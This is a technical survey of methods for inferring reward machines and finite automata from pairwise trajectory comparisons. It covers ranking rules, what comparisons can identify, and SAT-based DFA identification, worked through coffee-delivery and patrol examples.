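# Inferring reward machines and finite automata from pairwise trajectory preferences

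## Reward machines, finite automata and queries to a teacher

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that determines rewards in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The automaton reads a record of an episode step by step, and the reward at each step depends on the state that earlier events have led to. It can therefore express tasks that must be done in order, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-authors introduced reward machines in 2018, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes them more fully. In their setting, a programmer usually writes the machine. Since 2023, a few researchers have tried to infer a reward machine, or a related finite automaton, from a teacher's answers about which of two episodes is better. Four papers, published between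 2023 and 2025, make up most of this literature.

### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that depends only on the latest transition (the current state, the action and the next state). A reward with this property is Markovian. Many ordinary tasks have rewards that are not. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example in OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid commonly used to test reward machines. An agent starts at square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down two squares to the office at (4, 4), where it earns a reward of 1. If it had walked straight down from the start, it would have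 earned nothing, even though its last step, from (4, 5) into the office, would have been the same. No function of the last transition can return both 1 and 0 for the same step. Neider (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, gives a smaller example with penalties, in which the route A, B, C, D earns 1 and the route A, C, D earns −1, though both end with a step from C to D.

A trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, holds far more detail than such a task needs. A labelling function discards most of it. The function maps each transition to the set of relevant events that hold there, chosen from a finite list fixed in advance, and each set counts as one symbol. A whole trajectory therefore becomes a word, which is a finite sequence of symbols. The successful coffee route becomes { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, where the first symbol belongs to the starting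 square. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a patrol task in which the agent must visit four rooms in order. A path through three squares of room A, one of room B and one of room C becomes the word AAABC, which does not record which squares the agent visited within each room.

The labels must preserve all the information the reward depends on. If two trajectories yield the same word but deserve different rewards, no automaton that reads only the words can distinguish them. The comparison-based methods all start from words, so they assume a labelling function that works. Parac and colleagues criticise this assumption in reward machine learning generally, because sensors and classifiers make mistakes and wrong labels lead to wrong machines. Their method, from October 2026, handles uncertain labels but does not learn from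 comparisons.

### Three kinds of automaton

The simplest automaton in this literature is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of symbols, a transition function δ that gives the next state for every state and symbol, an initial state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The DFA starts in q₀ and reads a word symbol by symbol. It accepts the word if it ends in a state in F and rejects it otherwise.

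A Moore machine has states and transitions like a DFA, but each state has an output value instead of being marked "accepting" or "rejecting". The output of a word is the value of the state in which the word ends. The values may be rewards, or classes such as "safe", "risky" and "dangerous". A DFA is a Moore machine with two possible outputs.

In a Mealy machine, each transition has an output, so the output at a step depends on both the current state and the input symbol. A reward machine is a Mealy machine whose input symbols come from a labelling function and whose outputs are numerical rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a "simple" reward machine and reserve "reward machine" for a more general device that gives the agent a whole reward function in each state. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward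 machine" for the simple kind, as does most work on learning reward machines.

This example can be worked by hand and uses two symbols, c for reaching the coffee machine and o for reaching the office. Steps where neither happens don't affect this task, so the words can omit them. The reward machine has three states: u0 (no coffee yet), u1 (has coffee) and u2 (delivered). Each cell below gives the next state and the reward.

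| State | on c | on o |
|---|---|---|
| u0 | u1, reward 0 | u0, reward 0 |
| u1 | u1, reward 0 | u2, reward 1 |
| u2 | u2, reward 0 | u2, reward 0 |

On the word occoo, the machine stays in u0, moves to u1, stays there, moves to u2 and stays there. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, so only the first delivery earns a reward.

The reward becomes Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, so an agent that tracks both can use standard algorithms. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine's structure to reuse experience. If the agent wanders into the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but it can replay the same steps as though the machine had been in u1 and learn how to reach the office once it has the coffee. A finite machine can separate histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, so it cannot, for instance, keep an unbounded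 count of how often the agent has visited a place.

Converting a reward machine into a Moore machine moves the reward on each transition to the state that the transition enters. If a state's incoming transitions have different rewards, the state must split, so each Moore state pairs a reward machine state with the reward on the transition into it. In the coffee task, transitions into u2 give reward 1 at delivery and 0 at every later step, so u2 becomes two states. The initial state needs an output before any symbol is read, and 0 is the natural choice.

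| Moore state | Pair | Output | on c | on o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (u0, 0) | 0 | has coffee | start |
| has coffee | (u1, 0) | 0 | has coffee | just delivered |
| just delivered | (u2, 1) | 1 | finished | finished |
| finished | (u2, 0) | 0 | finished | finished |

With n states and k distinct rewards there are at most n × k such pairs. Here there are six, but no word reaches (u0, 1) or (u1, 1). To convert the Moore machine back into a reward machine, one labels each transition with the output of the state it enters. "Just delivered" and "finished" then behave identically, since both lead to "finished" with reward 0 on either symbol, and merging them restores the original three states. The conversion matters in practice because REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), learns a Moore machine and turns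 it into a reward machine only at the end.

The coffee task has only the outputs 0 and 1, so its Moore form is also a DFA, with "just delivered" as the accepting state. It accepts exactly the words whose last symbol completes the first delivery, which consist of any number of o's, then one or more c's, then a single o.

### What a learner can ask

The teacher, in this literature, is whoever answers the learner's questions, whether a person or a program. Four kinds of query recur.

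| Query | Example on the coffee task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: does the automaton accept this word? | Does it accept co? | Yes |
| Value: what is the output of this word? | What is the output of coo? | 0 |
| Comparison: which of these two words is better? | co or oc? | co |
| Equivalence: is this automaton right? | Is the task a single state that always pays 0? | No; the word co is a counterexample |

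Methods differ in the answers they allow to a comparison query. REMAP's teacher may prefer either word or declare them equal. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth answer, "incomparable", for a teacher who has no ranking of the two. What an answer implies about the underlying rewards depends on how the teacher ranks words, for example by final output or by total reward. The preference for co over oc holds under both rules, but it doesn't determine the reward values by itself, since rewards of 1 and 0 would explain it and so would 10 and 3.

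An equivalence query is much harder for the teacher to answer. The teacher must check the proposed automaton on every possible word and, if it disagrees with the true automaton on any word, return such a word as a counterexample. In REMAP the teacher also gives the correct output for the counterexample, so the learner receives some concrete values and does not learn from preferences alone. Shah and colleagues say that exact equivalence queries are often impractical and that practitioners approximate them by testing samples of words.

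In passive learning, the learner cannot ask queries and must find an automaton that fits a fixed set of data. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) uses passive learning on a finite list of pairs of words, each labeled "indifferent", "preferred" or "incomparable". In active learning, the learner chooses its queries as it goes, as in L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from membership and equivalence queries.

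The difference appears even in the coffee task. If every word in a fixed set contains at most one o, the set cannot distinguish the true machine, which gives a reward only once, from a machine that gives a reward at every office visit after the first coffee. An active learner can distinguish them by asking the teacher to compare co with coo. Passive learning, however, can use existing comparisons and doesn't need a teacher to be available for queries.

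### Learning from observed rewards, and the case for comparisons

Earlier methods for learning reward machines mostly let the agent see its rewards. Xu and colleagues interleave learning a policy, using a guess at the machine, with revising that guess. Whenever an episode yields rewards that the guess did not predict, the algorithm stores the episode's word and reward sequence, then searches for the smallest machine that reproduces all the stored data. The search is hard in the worst case because deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, which finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist, and they raise k from 1 until they find a machine that fits. They concede that this does not scale to large problems, which require faster heuristics.

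On the coffee task, the loop might go as follows. The agent starts with a one-state machine that always gives a reward of 0. It then sees an episode with the word co and rewards 0, 1, which contradicts this machine. The smallest machine that fits has one state and gives a reward of 1 for every o. When the agent visits the office without coffee and earns 0, it has to add a second state. It has to add a third when episodes that continue after the delivery, such as coo and coco, earn nothing more. Each correction relies on a reward that the agent saw at a particular step.

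In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a simulated car must cross a residential area, stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not at all on priority roads. Their method converged to optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while the two baselines, Q-learning and a hierarchical method, had near-zero average reward after up to two million steps.

When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards may not be the most useful one. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2019 conference paper, takes as its main example a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, where the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie reproduces the rewards perfectly but stores no information about where the cookie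 might be. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for the machine whose state best helps to predict the next observation. That objective is meant to give the agent the memory it needs to act. If the aim is instead to recover what a teacher wants, the smallest faithful machine is the natural target, and the comparison-based methods mostly aim for it.

Learning from observed rewards requires an existing reward function that the learner can sample. In a simulator, a programmer has already written one. Outside a simulator there is often no such function, and somebody would have to score each episode. Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, add that examples with explicit values are hard to collect when the behaviour is rare or the sequence is dangerous to carry out. One alternative is to learn from demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues infer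 a reward machine from an optimal policy: if the agent acts differently in the same place after two different words, the words must have led to different machine states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the need for labels as well. Both approaches need an agent that already performs the task well.

To give a comparison, someone only has to recognise the better of two attempts. Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies of human feedback in which people gave comparisons more readily and more accurately than yes-or-no labels, and the REMAP paper cites similar findings that favour comparisons over numerical scores. This evidence supports using comparisons, but it comes from other learning problems and doesn't establish that people can reliably compare the long, contrived words that an automaton learner may present. Shah and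 colleagues also acknowledge that each comparison carries less information than a label. Comparisons can also come from data on many people's behaviour. For example, Hsiung and colleagues suggest ranking drivers' manoeuvres around debris in the road by how often each occurs in camera footage.

Researchers came late to learning automata from this kind of data. Shah and colleagues combined comparisons with membership queries to learn DFAs in July 2023, and REMAP, which uses comparisons and equivalence queries, followed in August. According to the REMAP paper, no earlier method learned finite automata from preferences with guarantees of termination and correctness like those of L*. In 2024, Hsiung and colleagues extended the approach to teachers who compare sums or products of the values along a word. Rahmani and Fu's work on fixed sets of comparisons appeared in May 2025.

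## What a comparison says about a finite-state reward

A comparison only puts two words in order, and the learner must infer an automaton from that order. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice between gambles, to trajectories and finds that they allow every possible ordering. In the coffee task, a teacher who prefers co to oc could rank occo anywhere without violating those axioms. To draw conclusions about words it has not asked about, the learner must therefore assume a rule that ties the teacher's ranking to the automaton. Researchers have used four such rules.

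### Four rules for ranking words

Under the final-output rule, the teacher compares two words by the outputs of the states they end in. Let f(w) = L(δ(q₀, w)), where δ(q₀, w) is the state the automaton reaches from q₀ after reading w, and L gives that state's output. The teacher prefers x to y if f(x) > f(y) and calls them equal if f(x) = f(y). Hsiung and colleagues assume this rule in REMAP. It suits outputs that are ordered classes, such as "safe" and "risky", because the final output is then the class of the whole sequence, which is what the teacher should compare. In a reward machine, however, the final output is the reward for the last step, so the teacher must ignore all earlier rewards.

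Shah and colleagues use a weaker rule for DFAs. Write φ(w) = 1 if the automaton accepts w and φ(w) = 0 if it rejects w, and write x ≤ y if the teacher ranks y at least as high as x. The preferences are membership-respecting if

x ≤ y ⟹ φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

A strict preference between two words does not imply that the automaton accepts one and rejects the other, because a teacher who accepts every route below a certain cost may still prefer the cheaper of two accepted routes. A strict preference for y over x therefore excludes only one of the four possible labellings, in which the automaton accepts x and rejects y. An answer of "equal" means that the automaton accepts both words or rejects both, and "incomparable" excludes none of the four.

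Rahmani and Fu's preference automaton, or PDFA, is a DFA that replaces acceptance with a function λ giving each state a rank, where the ranks are only partially ordered. If word x ends in state p and word y in state q, the teacher prefers x when λ(p) ≻ λ(q), prefers y when λ(q) ≻ λ(p), is indifferent when λ(p) = λ(q), and otherwise calls the words incomparable. In their main example, a robot bee pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to start with the tulips and then pollinate at least one other type, and least wants it to pollinate nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids both fall in between, and the supervisor does not rank them against each other.

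Incomparable outcomes are different from equal ones. If an outcome is incomparable to two others, one of which is better than the other, treating both pairs as ties would make those two equal as well. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, call incomparability common in human feedback and surprisingly overlooked. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) attributes some of it to conflicts between objectives. We can often express such an order by giving each outcome several scores and preferring one outcome to another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on one. Two scores are enough for the garden: (2, 2) for the best outcome, (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the incomparable pair, and (0, 0) for the worst. Drago and colleagues show that finding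 the smallest number of scores is NP-hard in general.

The return rule counts the whole trajectory. If the reward machine pays r₁, …, rₙ along w, the return is

G(w) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives the plain sum. The teacher prefers x to y if G(x) > G(y) and calls them equal if the returns are equal. A reinforcement learning agent also maximises return, so teacher and agent share a yardstick. Hsiung and colleagues adopted this rule in QUINTIC, their 2024 algorithm, and described ranking by final class as "simplistic".

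All four rules assume that the teacher always follows the ranking, whereas random choice models assume only that the teacher is more likely to choose the better word.

### The words co and coc

In the coffee task, the word co describes a delivery, and coc describes a delivery followed by another visit to the coffee machine. The reward machine outputs 0, 1 on co and 0, 1, 0 on coc. Under the final-output rule, co ranks higher because its last reward is 1 and the last reward of coc is 0. Under the return rule, the two words tie because both returns are 1 without discounting and γ with it.

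Hsiung and colleagues proved that REMAP finds the correct smallest machine, but their proof assumes the final-output rule. Suppose the teacher instead ranks by undiscounted return. Every word that includes a delivery then has value 1, and every other word has value 0. A three-state Moore machine that outputs 0 in "no coffee" and "has coffee" and 1 in "delivered" fits every comparison. But when it is converted into a reward machine, it gives a reward of 1 at the delivery and at every later step, so an agent trained on it would get more reward by prolonging the episode. Only the numerical values that come with counterexamples could reveal the mistake, and only if the teacher reports last rewards instead of returns.

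The problem disappears if the episode ends at the delivery. No trajectory then produces coc, and the last reward equals the undiscounted return on the remaining words. REMAP still generates queries about words such as coc, because it builds its queries by joining prefixes and suffixes. For their experiments, Hsiung and colleagues extended the tasks with an absorbing "HALT" state, which lets a programmed teacher answer queries about words that run past the end of the episode, but a person would have no trajectory to watch for those words.

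### Which rule people are likely to follow

Someone who watches a whole trajectory has little reason to judge it by its last step. If a robot delivers the coffee and then goes back to the machine, most people would presumably still count that as a success. Return is a more plausible rule than judging by the last step, but it is also incomplete.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and pays a small cost for each step. One trajectory costs 1 and moves left, away from the treasure. Another costs 2 but makes progress towards it. The return rule favours the cheaper trajectory, while a person who thinks that the left side is a dead end would prefer the other. Marklund and Van Roy therefore propose the bootstrapped return, which adds to the rewards so far the future reward that the person expects from the final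 state:

r₁ + … + rₙ + V(final state).

The expectation V need not be accurate. A person who believes that leaving the grid on the left leads to the right-hand side would choose the left-moving trajectory for the same goal. An earlier proposal by Knox and colleagues scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. A learner can recover the goal from choices scored this way only if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct.

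In the coffee task, suppose a person expects a future reward of 0.8 before the robot has coffee, 0.9 once it has coffee, and 0 after delivery. The rules then give different results for three simple pairs.

| Pair | Final output | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Sum plus expected future reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| co or coc | co | tie | tie | tie |
| co or oco | tie | tie | co | tie |
| c or o | tie | tie | tie | c |

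Preferring c to o is natural, since the robot has done half the job. A learner that assumes the final-output rule would misread this preference. It would have to give the states increasing outputs, for example 0 for "no coffee", 1 for "has coffee" and 2 for "delivered". In the resulting reward machine, every further visit to the coffee machine gives a reward of 1. If the episode ends at the delivery, the agent does best by going back to the coffee machine for as long as it can.

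A learner that assumes the plain sum could fit the same answers with a reward of 0.1 for the first coffee, 0.1 for the delivery and 0 otherwise, so repeated visits earn nothing. These rewards differ from the true ones by potential shaping, which adds to each transition's reward the value of the state it enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. The plain sum can fit the answers here because the person's expectations depend only on the machine state. In practice they would also depend on things that the labels omit, such as the distance to the office. Marklund and Van Roy warn that a learner that assumes plain returns does not generally recover the right reward from people who look ahead.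 They suggest fitting V together with the rewards, but none of the main papers on learning automata from comparisons does this.

Membership-respecting preferences accommodate the choice of c over o more easily, because the DFA rejects both words and the teacher may therefore rank them in either order.

There is little evidence about which rule people follow when they compare trajectories. Marklund and Van Roy rely on examples like the treasure and on an earlier experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which rewards learned under the plain-return assumption ended up expressing anticipated rewards. That is a good reason to doubt the return rule for unfinished trajectories, but it doesn't show which rule people would follow when they compare words from a reward machine task. The REMAP and QUINTIC experiments cannot show this either, because Hsiung and colleagues programmed the teachers to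 follow the assumed rule.

### A patrol with infinitely many levels

The coffee task has only two possible undiscounted returns, 0 and 1, so a finite automaton can record the return in its states. This does not hold for a repeating task. Suppose an agent patrols between rooms a and b and receives a reward of 1 for each completed loop. A reward machine for this task needs only two states. In "waiting for a", the symbol a leads to "waiting for b" and gives reward 0. In "waiting for b", the symbol b leads back to "waiting for a" and gives reward 1. The other two transitions leave the state unchanged and give reward 0.

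The words ab, abab, ababab, ... have returns 1, 2, 3, ..., so a teacher who follows the return rule has a strict preference for the longer of any two. In a PDFA with k states, at least two of the first k + 1 words must end in the same state and therefore have the same rank, although the teacher prefers the longer one. This holds for every k, so no PDFA can represent the teacher's preference order. Rahmani and Fu call a preference order "regular" if some PDFA represents it, and the patrol order is therefore not regular. The two-state reward machine can represent it because the addition takes place outside the machine.

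Discounting still leaves infinitely many return levels. With γ = 0.9, the returns after one, two and three completed loops are 0.9, about 1.63 and about 2.22, and they keep rising towards about 4.74 without reaching it. A limit on episode length makes the number of levels finite, but an automaton that ranks words of up to 100 symbols would need at least 51 states to distinguish 0 to 50 completed loops.

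For undiscounted returns, the order is regular exactly when the rewards around every reachable cycle of the reward machine add up to zero. In that case, only finitely many returns are possible, and an automaton can store the current one in its state. Repeating a cycle with a nonzero sum produces a new return each time, so the number of possible returns is infinite.

Patrolling is also one of the OfficeWorld tasks on which Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP. The method can learn it because their teacher compares trajectories only by their last reward. This teacher ranks one loop and two loops equally, and it prefers ab, a single loop, to ababa, which contains two loops and a further visit to room a. A person who wants the rooms patrolled would be unlikely to give these answers.

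### What the answers can determine

Hsiung and colleagues define two standards for judging a learned automaton f̂ against the true automaton f. The two automata are exactly equivalent if f̂(w) = f(w) for every word w. They are order-respecting equivalent if they rank every pair of words the same way, so that f̂(x) > f̂(y) exactly when f(x) > f(y). Exact equivalence implies order-respecting equivalence, but the reverse does not hold. In the coffee task, for example, replacing the outputs 0 and 1 with 3 and 10 preserves the ranking of all words.

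Under the final-output rule, comparisons can establish order-respecting equivalence but nothing stronger. They identify the states because two words lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when every continuation gives them equal outputs. For example, c and o both have output 0, but the teacher prefers co to oo, so c and o must lead to different states. Comparisons also give the order of the outputs, but they cannot determine the numbers, since any relabelling that keeps the order produces the same answers. A known list of possible outputs narrows the choice. If the list is 0, 1 and 5 and the comparisons show only two levels, those levels could be 0 and 1, 0 and 5, or 1 and 5. REMAP gets the remaining information from the values that come with counterexamples.

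The exact reward values, which comparisons leave undetermined, can change what the agent does. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each item of mail and either 2 or 5 for each coffee. The two versions are order-respecting equivalent under the final-output rule. But if the agent has time to deliver only three items of mail or one coffee, it should deliver the mail in the first version and the coffee in the second.

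Rahmani and Fu's ranks have no numerical values, so the question does not arise for a PDFA. They call two PDFAs equivalent if comparing any pair of words gives the same result in both, including "incomparable", regardless of how the ranks are named.

The return rule can reveal more about the numbers. If the teacher says that five items of mail equal one coffee, the coffee must be worth five times as much as one item of mail. This works only when the agent can earn a reward repeatedly. If the agent can earn x for mail and a larger reward y for coffee, each only once, the possible returns are always in the order 0, x, y, x + y, whether the rewards are 1 and 2 or 1 and 5. More generally, Skalse and colleagues state that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same preferences over trajectories. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never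 changes these preferences, because it multiplies every return by that number. This change is harmless because the agent's best policy stays the same.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the preference between two words, but only if they differ in length. The constant changes the undiscounted return of an n-step word by n times its value, so it cancels out when the learner compares words of equal length. It also cancels out with discounting, because words of equal length gain the same discounted amount. In the coffee task, subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step gives co a return of 0.8 and coc a return of 0.7, so their tie becomes a preference for co. Adding 0.1 instead gives returns of 1.2 and 1.3, so coc is preferred. A learner that compares only words of equal length cannot tell these two rewards apart, although the first encourages the agent to finish quickly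 and the second encourages it to delay.

The return rule also makes the state structure harder to recover. Under the final-output rule, one comparison shows whether two outputs are equal. Under the return rule, the teacher compares totals, so the learner has to infer a single step's reward from the difference between two totals whose sizes it doesn't know. Hsiung and colleagues show that for some pairs of steps, the comparisons don't determine which reward is larger or whether the two are equal. In those cases QUINTIC has to guess, and it backtracks if the guess fails.

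Membership-respecting preferences determine the least. Automata that accept every word or reject every word are consistent with any set of answers, because no answer can then rank a rejected word above an accepted one. Comparisons can rule out other automata. Shah and colleagues point out that if one candidate accepts x but not y and another accepts y but not x, any answer except "incomparable" eliminates at least one of them. Suppose that a teacher ranks co above c and c above o. Of the eight ways to label these three words, four remain: accept none, accept only co, accept co and c, or accept all three. The learner can find out which is correct with two membership queries, starting with c.

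## Finding the smallest automaton with a SAT solver

Many automata usually fit a given set of labels and comparisons. Shah and colleagues look for the smallest one, using a method first developed for labels alone. The labels-only problem, called DFA identification, is to find a DFA with as few states as possible that accepts every word in one finite set and rejects every word in another. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, argue from Occam's razor that a smaller DFA is a simpler and therefore more likely explanation of the examples. The problem is NP-hard, and early researchers mostly settled for greedy methods that may miss the smallest automaton. According to Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), research moved towards exact solutions as SAT solvers became more powerful.

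### Colouring a prefix tree

*Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers* (Heule and Verwer, 2010) presents a compact way to encode this problem for a SAT solver. The first step is to build a prefix tree. Its root stands for the empty word ε, each branch for a symbol, and each node for the word spelled out on the way to it. Suppose that in the coffee task the teacher accepts co and rejects ε, c, o, coc, coco and cocco. The tree then has eight nodes, one for each of these seven words and one for cocc, which lies on the path to cocco and has no label.

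The tree is a kind of automaton, but it has a separate state for every node and cannot classify words that leave the tree. To get a smaller automaton, several nodes must share a state. Heule and Verwer treat this as a colouring problem, where each of k colours represents one state of the DFA. An accepted node and a rejected node cannot have the same colour. If two nodes have the same colour, their children along the same symbol must also share a colour, because a DFA in a given state has only one next state for each symbol. This second rule can force nodes with the same label to have different colours. For example, ε and c are both rejected, but they cannot share a colour, because o and co would then have to share one too, and the teacher rejects o and accepts co.

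The SAT solver works with true-or-false variables. x(v,i) means that node v has colour i, y(a,i,j) means that symbol a leads from state i to state j, and z(i) means that state i accepts. The constraints are clauses, and at least one of the alternatives listed in each clause must hold.

| Requirement | Clause |
|---|---|
| Node v has a colour | x(v,1) ∨ … ∨ x(v,k) |
| An accepted node v ends in an accepting state | ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) |
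| A rejected node v ends in a rejecting state | ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬z(i) |
| If parent p has colour i and its child v along symbol a has colour j, then a leads from i to j | ¬x(p,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j) ∨ y(a,i,j) |
| Symbol a leads from i to at most one state (for h < j) | ¬y(a,i,h) ∨ ¬y(a,i,j) |

The last row expresses determinism. For the eight-node tree and four colours, the encoding in the table has 68 variables and 196 clauses. With the y variables, the number of clauses grows linearly with the number of nodes and quadratically with k. Without them, the rule about children would need clauses for every pair of nodes reached by the same symbol, so the formula would grow quadratically with the number of nodes.

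Each formula fixes the number of colours, k. The learner starts with a small k and adds a colour each time the solver proves that no colouring exists. The first success gives a smallest automaton, because any DFA that classifies the words correctly also gives a valid colouring, in which each node's colour is the state it reaches. So if k − 1 colours are not enough, no DFA with k − 1 states can fit. A DFA with fewer states cannot fit either, since one could add unreachable states to it until it had k − 1.

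The search can start above k = 1. Heule and Verwer draw a graph that joins every two nodes that cannot share a colour, then use a fast greedy algorithm to look for a large clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. In the example, ε, c, co and coc form a clique. The least obvious pair is ε and coc, which conflict because merging them would also merge co with cocco. These four nodes need four colours, so the learner can start with k = 4. The solver succeeds on the first attempt because the DFA for the coffee task has four states.

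Heule and Verwer also add redundant clauses, which give the solver more information but do not change whether a solution exists. Some require each node to have only one colour and each symbol to lead somewhere from every state, and others list the conflicts between nodes. In their 2009 paper, *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, they tested an earlier version of the method on random automata with up to 21 states. The extra clauses made the formulas about four times as large, but with them the program was the fastest of the four tested on the hardest problems. Two searches based on merging nodes were faster on average.

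Much larger problems can be too hard for a solver. For a competition with automata of about 50 states, Heule and Verwer first merged nodes greedily until the remaining problem was small enough, then solved it exactly. On the hardest problems, this combination, together with a new merging heuristic and voting among several solutions, reached 95% accuracy on unseen words, compared with 52% for the standard greedy method. The final automaton may not be the smallest, because the solver cannot undo a bad early merge. Most reward machines in this literature have only a handful of states, so the exact method is usually feasible.

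### Symmetry breaking

The colours are interchangeable. If a DFA with four states fits the data, there are 4! = 24 ways to number its states, and without further constraints the solver treats them as different solutions. This matters little when a solution exists, because the solver needs to find only one. It can slow the search considerably when k is too small, because the solver may have to refute the same possibility once for each of the k! numberings, of which there are more than 3.6 million with ten colours.

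Symmetry breaking adds constraints that exclude most of these copies. Heule and Verwer also use the clique for this. They fix the colours of its nodes in advance, which is possible because those colours must all be different. If the clique has m nodes, only the other k − m colours can still be exchanged. In the coffee example, the clique uses all four colours, so no copies remain.

*BFS-based Symmetry Breaking Predicates for DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Shalyto and Zakirzyanov, 2015) numbers the states in the order in which a breadth-first search reaches them. The initial state gets number 1. The search then goes through the states in numerical order, follows each state's transitions alphabetically and gives every new state the next free number. In the coffee DFA, c leads from "start" to "has coffee", which becomes state 2. From there, o leads to "just delivered", which becomes state 3,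 and c then leads to "finished", state 4. No other numbering satisfies the added clauses. This method cannot be combined with the clique method because the two fix the numbers differently.

Published results conflict on which method is faster. Ulyantsev and colleagues reported in 2015 that the clique method was clearly faster when all labels were correct. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) reported the opposite for random automata. With 13 states, breadth-first numbering took 196 seconds on average and the clique method took 1,146. From 14 states on, the clique method solved fewer than half of the problems within an hour.

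Breadth-first numbering helps more clearly when some labels may be wrong, because the learner then can't tell for certain which nodes conflict and has no graph in which to look for a clique. In one 2015 test, the solver had to prove that no automaton with five states fitted the data even if 2% of the labels were wrong. Ulyantsev and colleagues report that all runs with breadth-first numbering finished, in 46 seconds on average, while only 30% of runs without it finished within the half-hour limit.

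### Clauses for comparisons

Shah and colleagues extend the encoding to membership-respecting preferences, under which a teacher never ranks a rejected word above an accepted one. They add both words of each comparison to the prefix tree. Suppose the teacher prefers v to w. If w is accepted, v must be accepted too, but the learner doesn't yet know in which states the words end. The constraint therefore covers every possible pair of states i and j:

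(x(w,j) ∧ x(v,i)) ⟹ (z(j) ⟹ z(i)).

In other words, if w ends in state j and v ends in state i, then i must accept whenever j does. Written as a clause, this becomes

¬x(w,j) ∨ ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬z(j) ∨ z(i).

Each comparison adds k² clauses, one for each choice of i and j. The k clauses in which i = j are always true, because they contain both z(i) and ¬z(i), so only the other k² − k constrain the automaton. With ten states and 200 comparisons, there are 20,000 clauses, of which 2,000 are always true. An auxiliary variable t that is true whenever w is accepted could reduce the number, much as the y variables do for transitions. The clauses ¬x(w,j) ∨ ¬z(j) ∨ t for every j, and ¬t ∨ ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) for every i, express the same constraint with 2k clauses, or 20 per comparison instead of 100.

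For an answer of "equal", the learner adds these clauses in both directions, and for "incomparable" it adds none.

Comparisons also affect the choice of symmetry breaking. A strict preference doesn't by itself stop the two nodes from sharing a colour. If a learner has many comparisons and few labels, the conflict graph has few edges and its cliques are small. Breadth-first numbering should then be the better choice, since it doesn't depend on labels.

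### An example with two labels and one comparison

Suppose the teacher accepts co, rejects ε and ranks oc below ε, perhaps because the robot has made a pointless trip to the office. The prefix tree has five nodes: ε, c, co, o and oc.

With one state, every node has colour 1. The label of co requires z(1) and the label of ε requires ¬z(1), so no solution exists.

With two states, let ε have colour 1. State 1 must reject, so co must have colour 2 and state 2 must accept. The comparison adds four clauses, with oc as w and ε as v. Two of them concern the case in which ε ends in state 2, which it does not, and one is always true because i = j = 1. The remaining clause is

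¬x(oc,2) ∨ ¬x(ε,1) ∨ ¬z(2) ∨ z(1).

The last three alternatives are false, so the first must be true, and oc cannot end in state 2. It must end in state 1, so the automaton rejects it. This follows from oc's rank below a rejected word, even though the teacher never labelled oc.

One automaton that satisfies all the clauses is the following.

| State | Accepts? | on c | on o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | no | 1 | 2 |
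| 2 | yes | 1 | 2 |

It accepts exactly the words that end in o. This fits all the teacher's answers, but accepting o is wrong, because a robot that goes to the office without coffee has delivered nothing. Every two-state automaton that fits the answers makes this mistake. If o ended in state 1, the automaton would be in the same state after o as after ε, so oc would end in the same state as c. Since oc ends in state 1, c would end there too. But then co would end in the same state as o, which is state 1, and the automaton would wrongly reject co.

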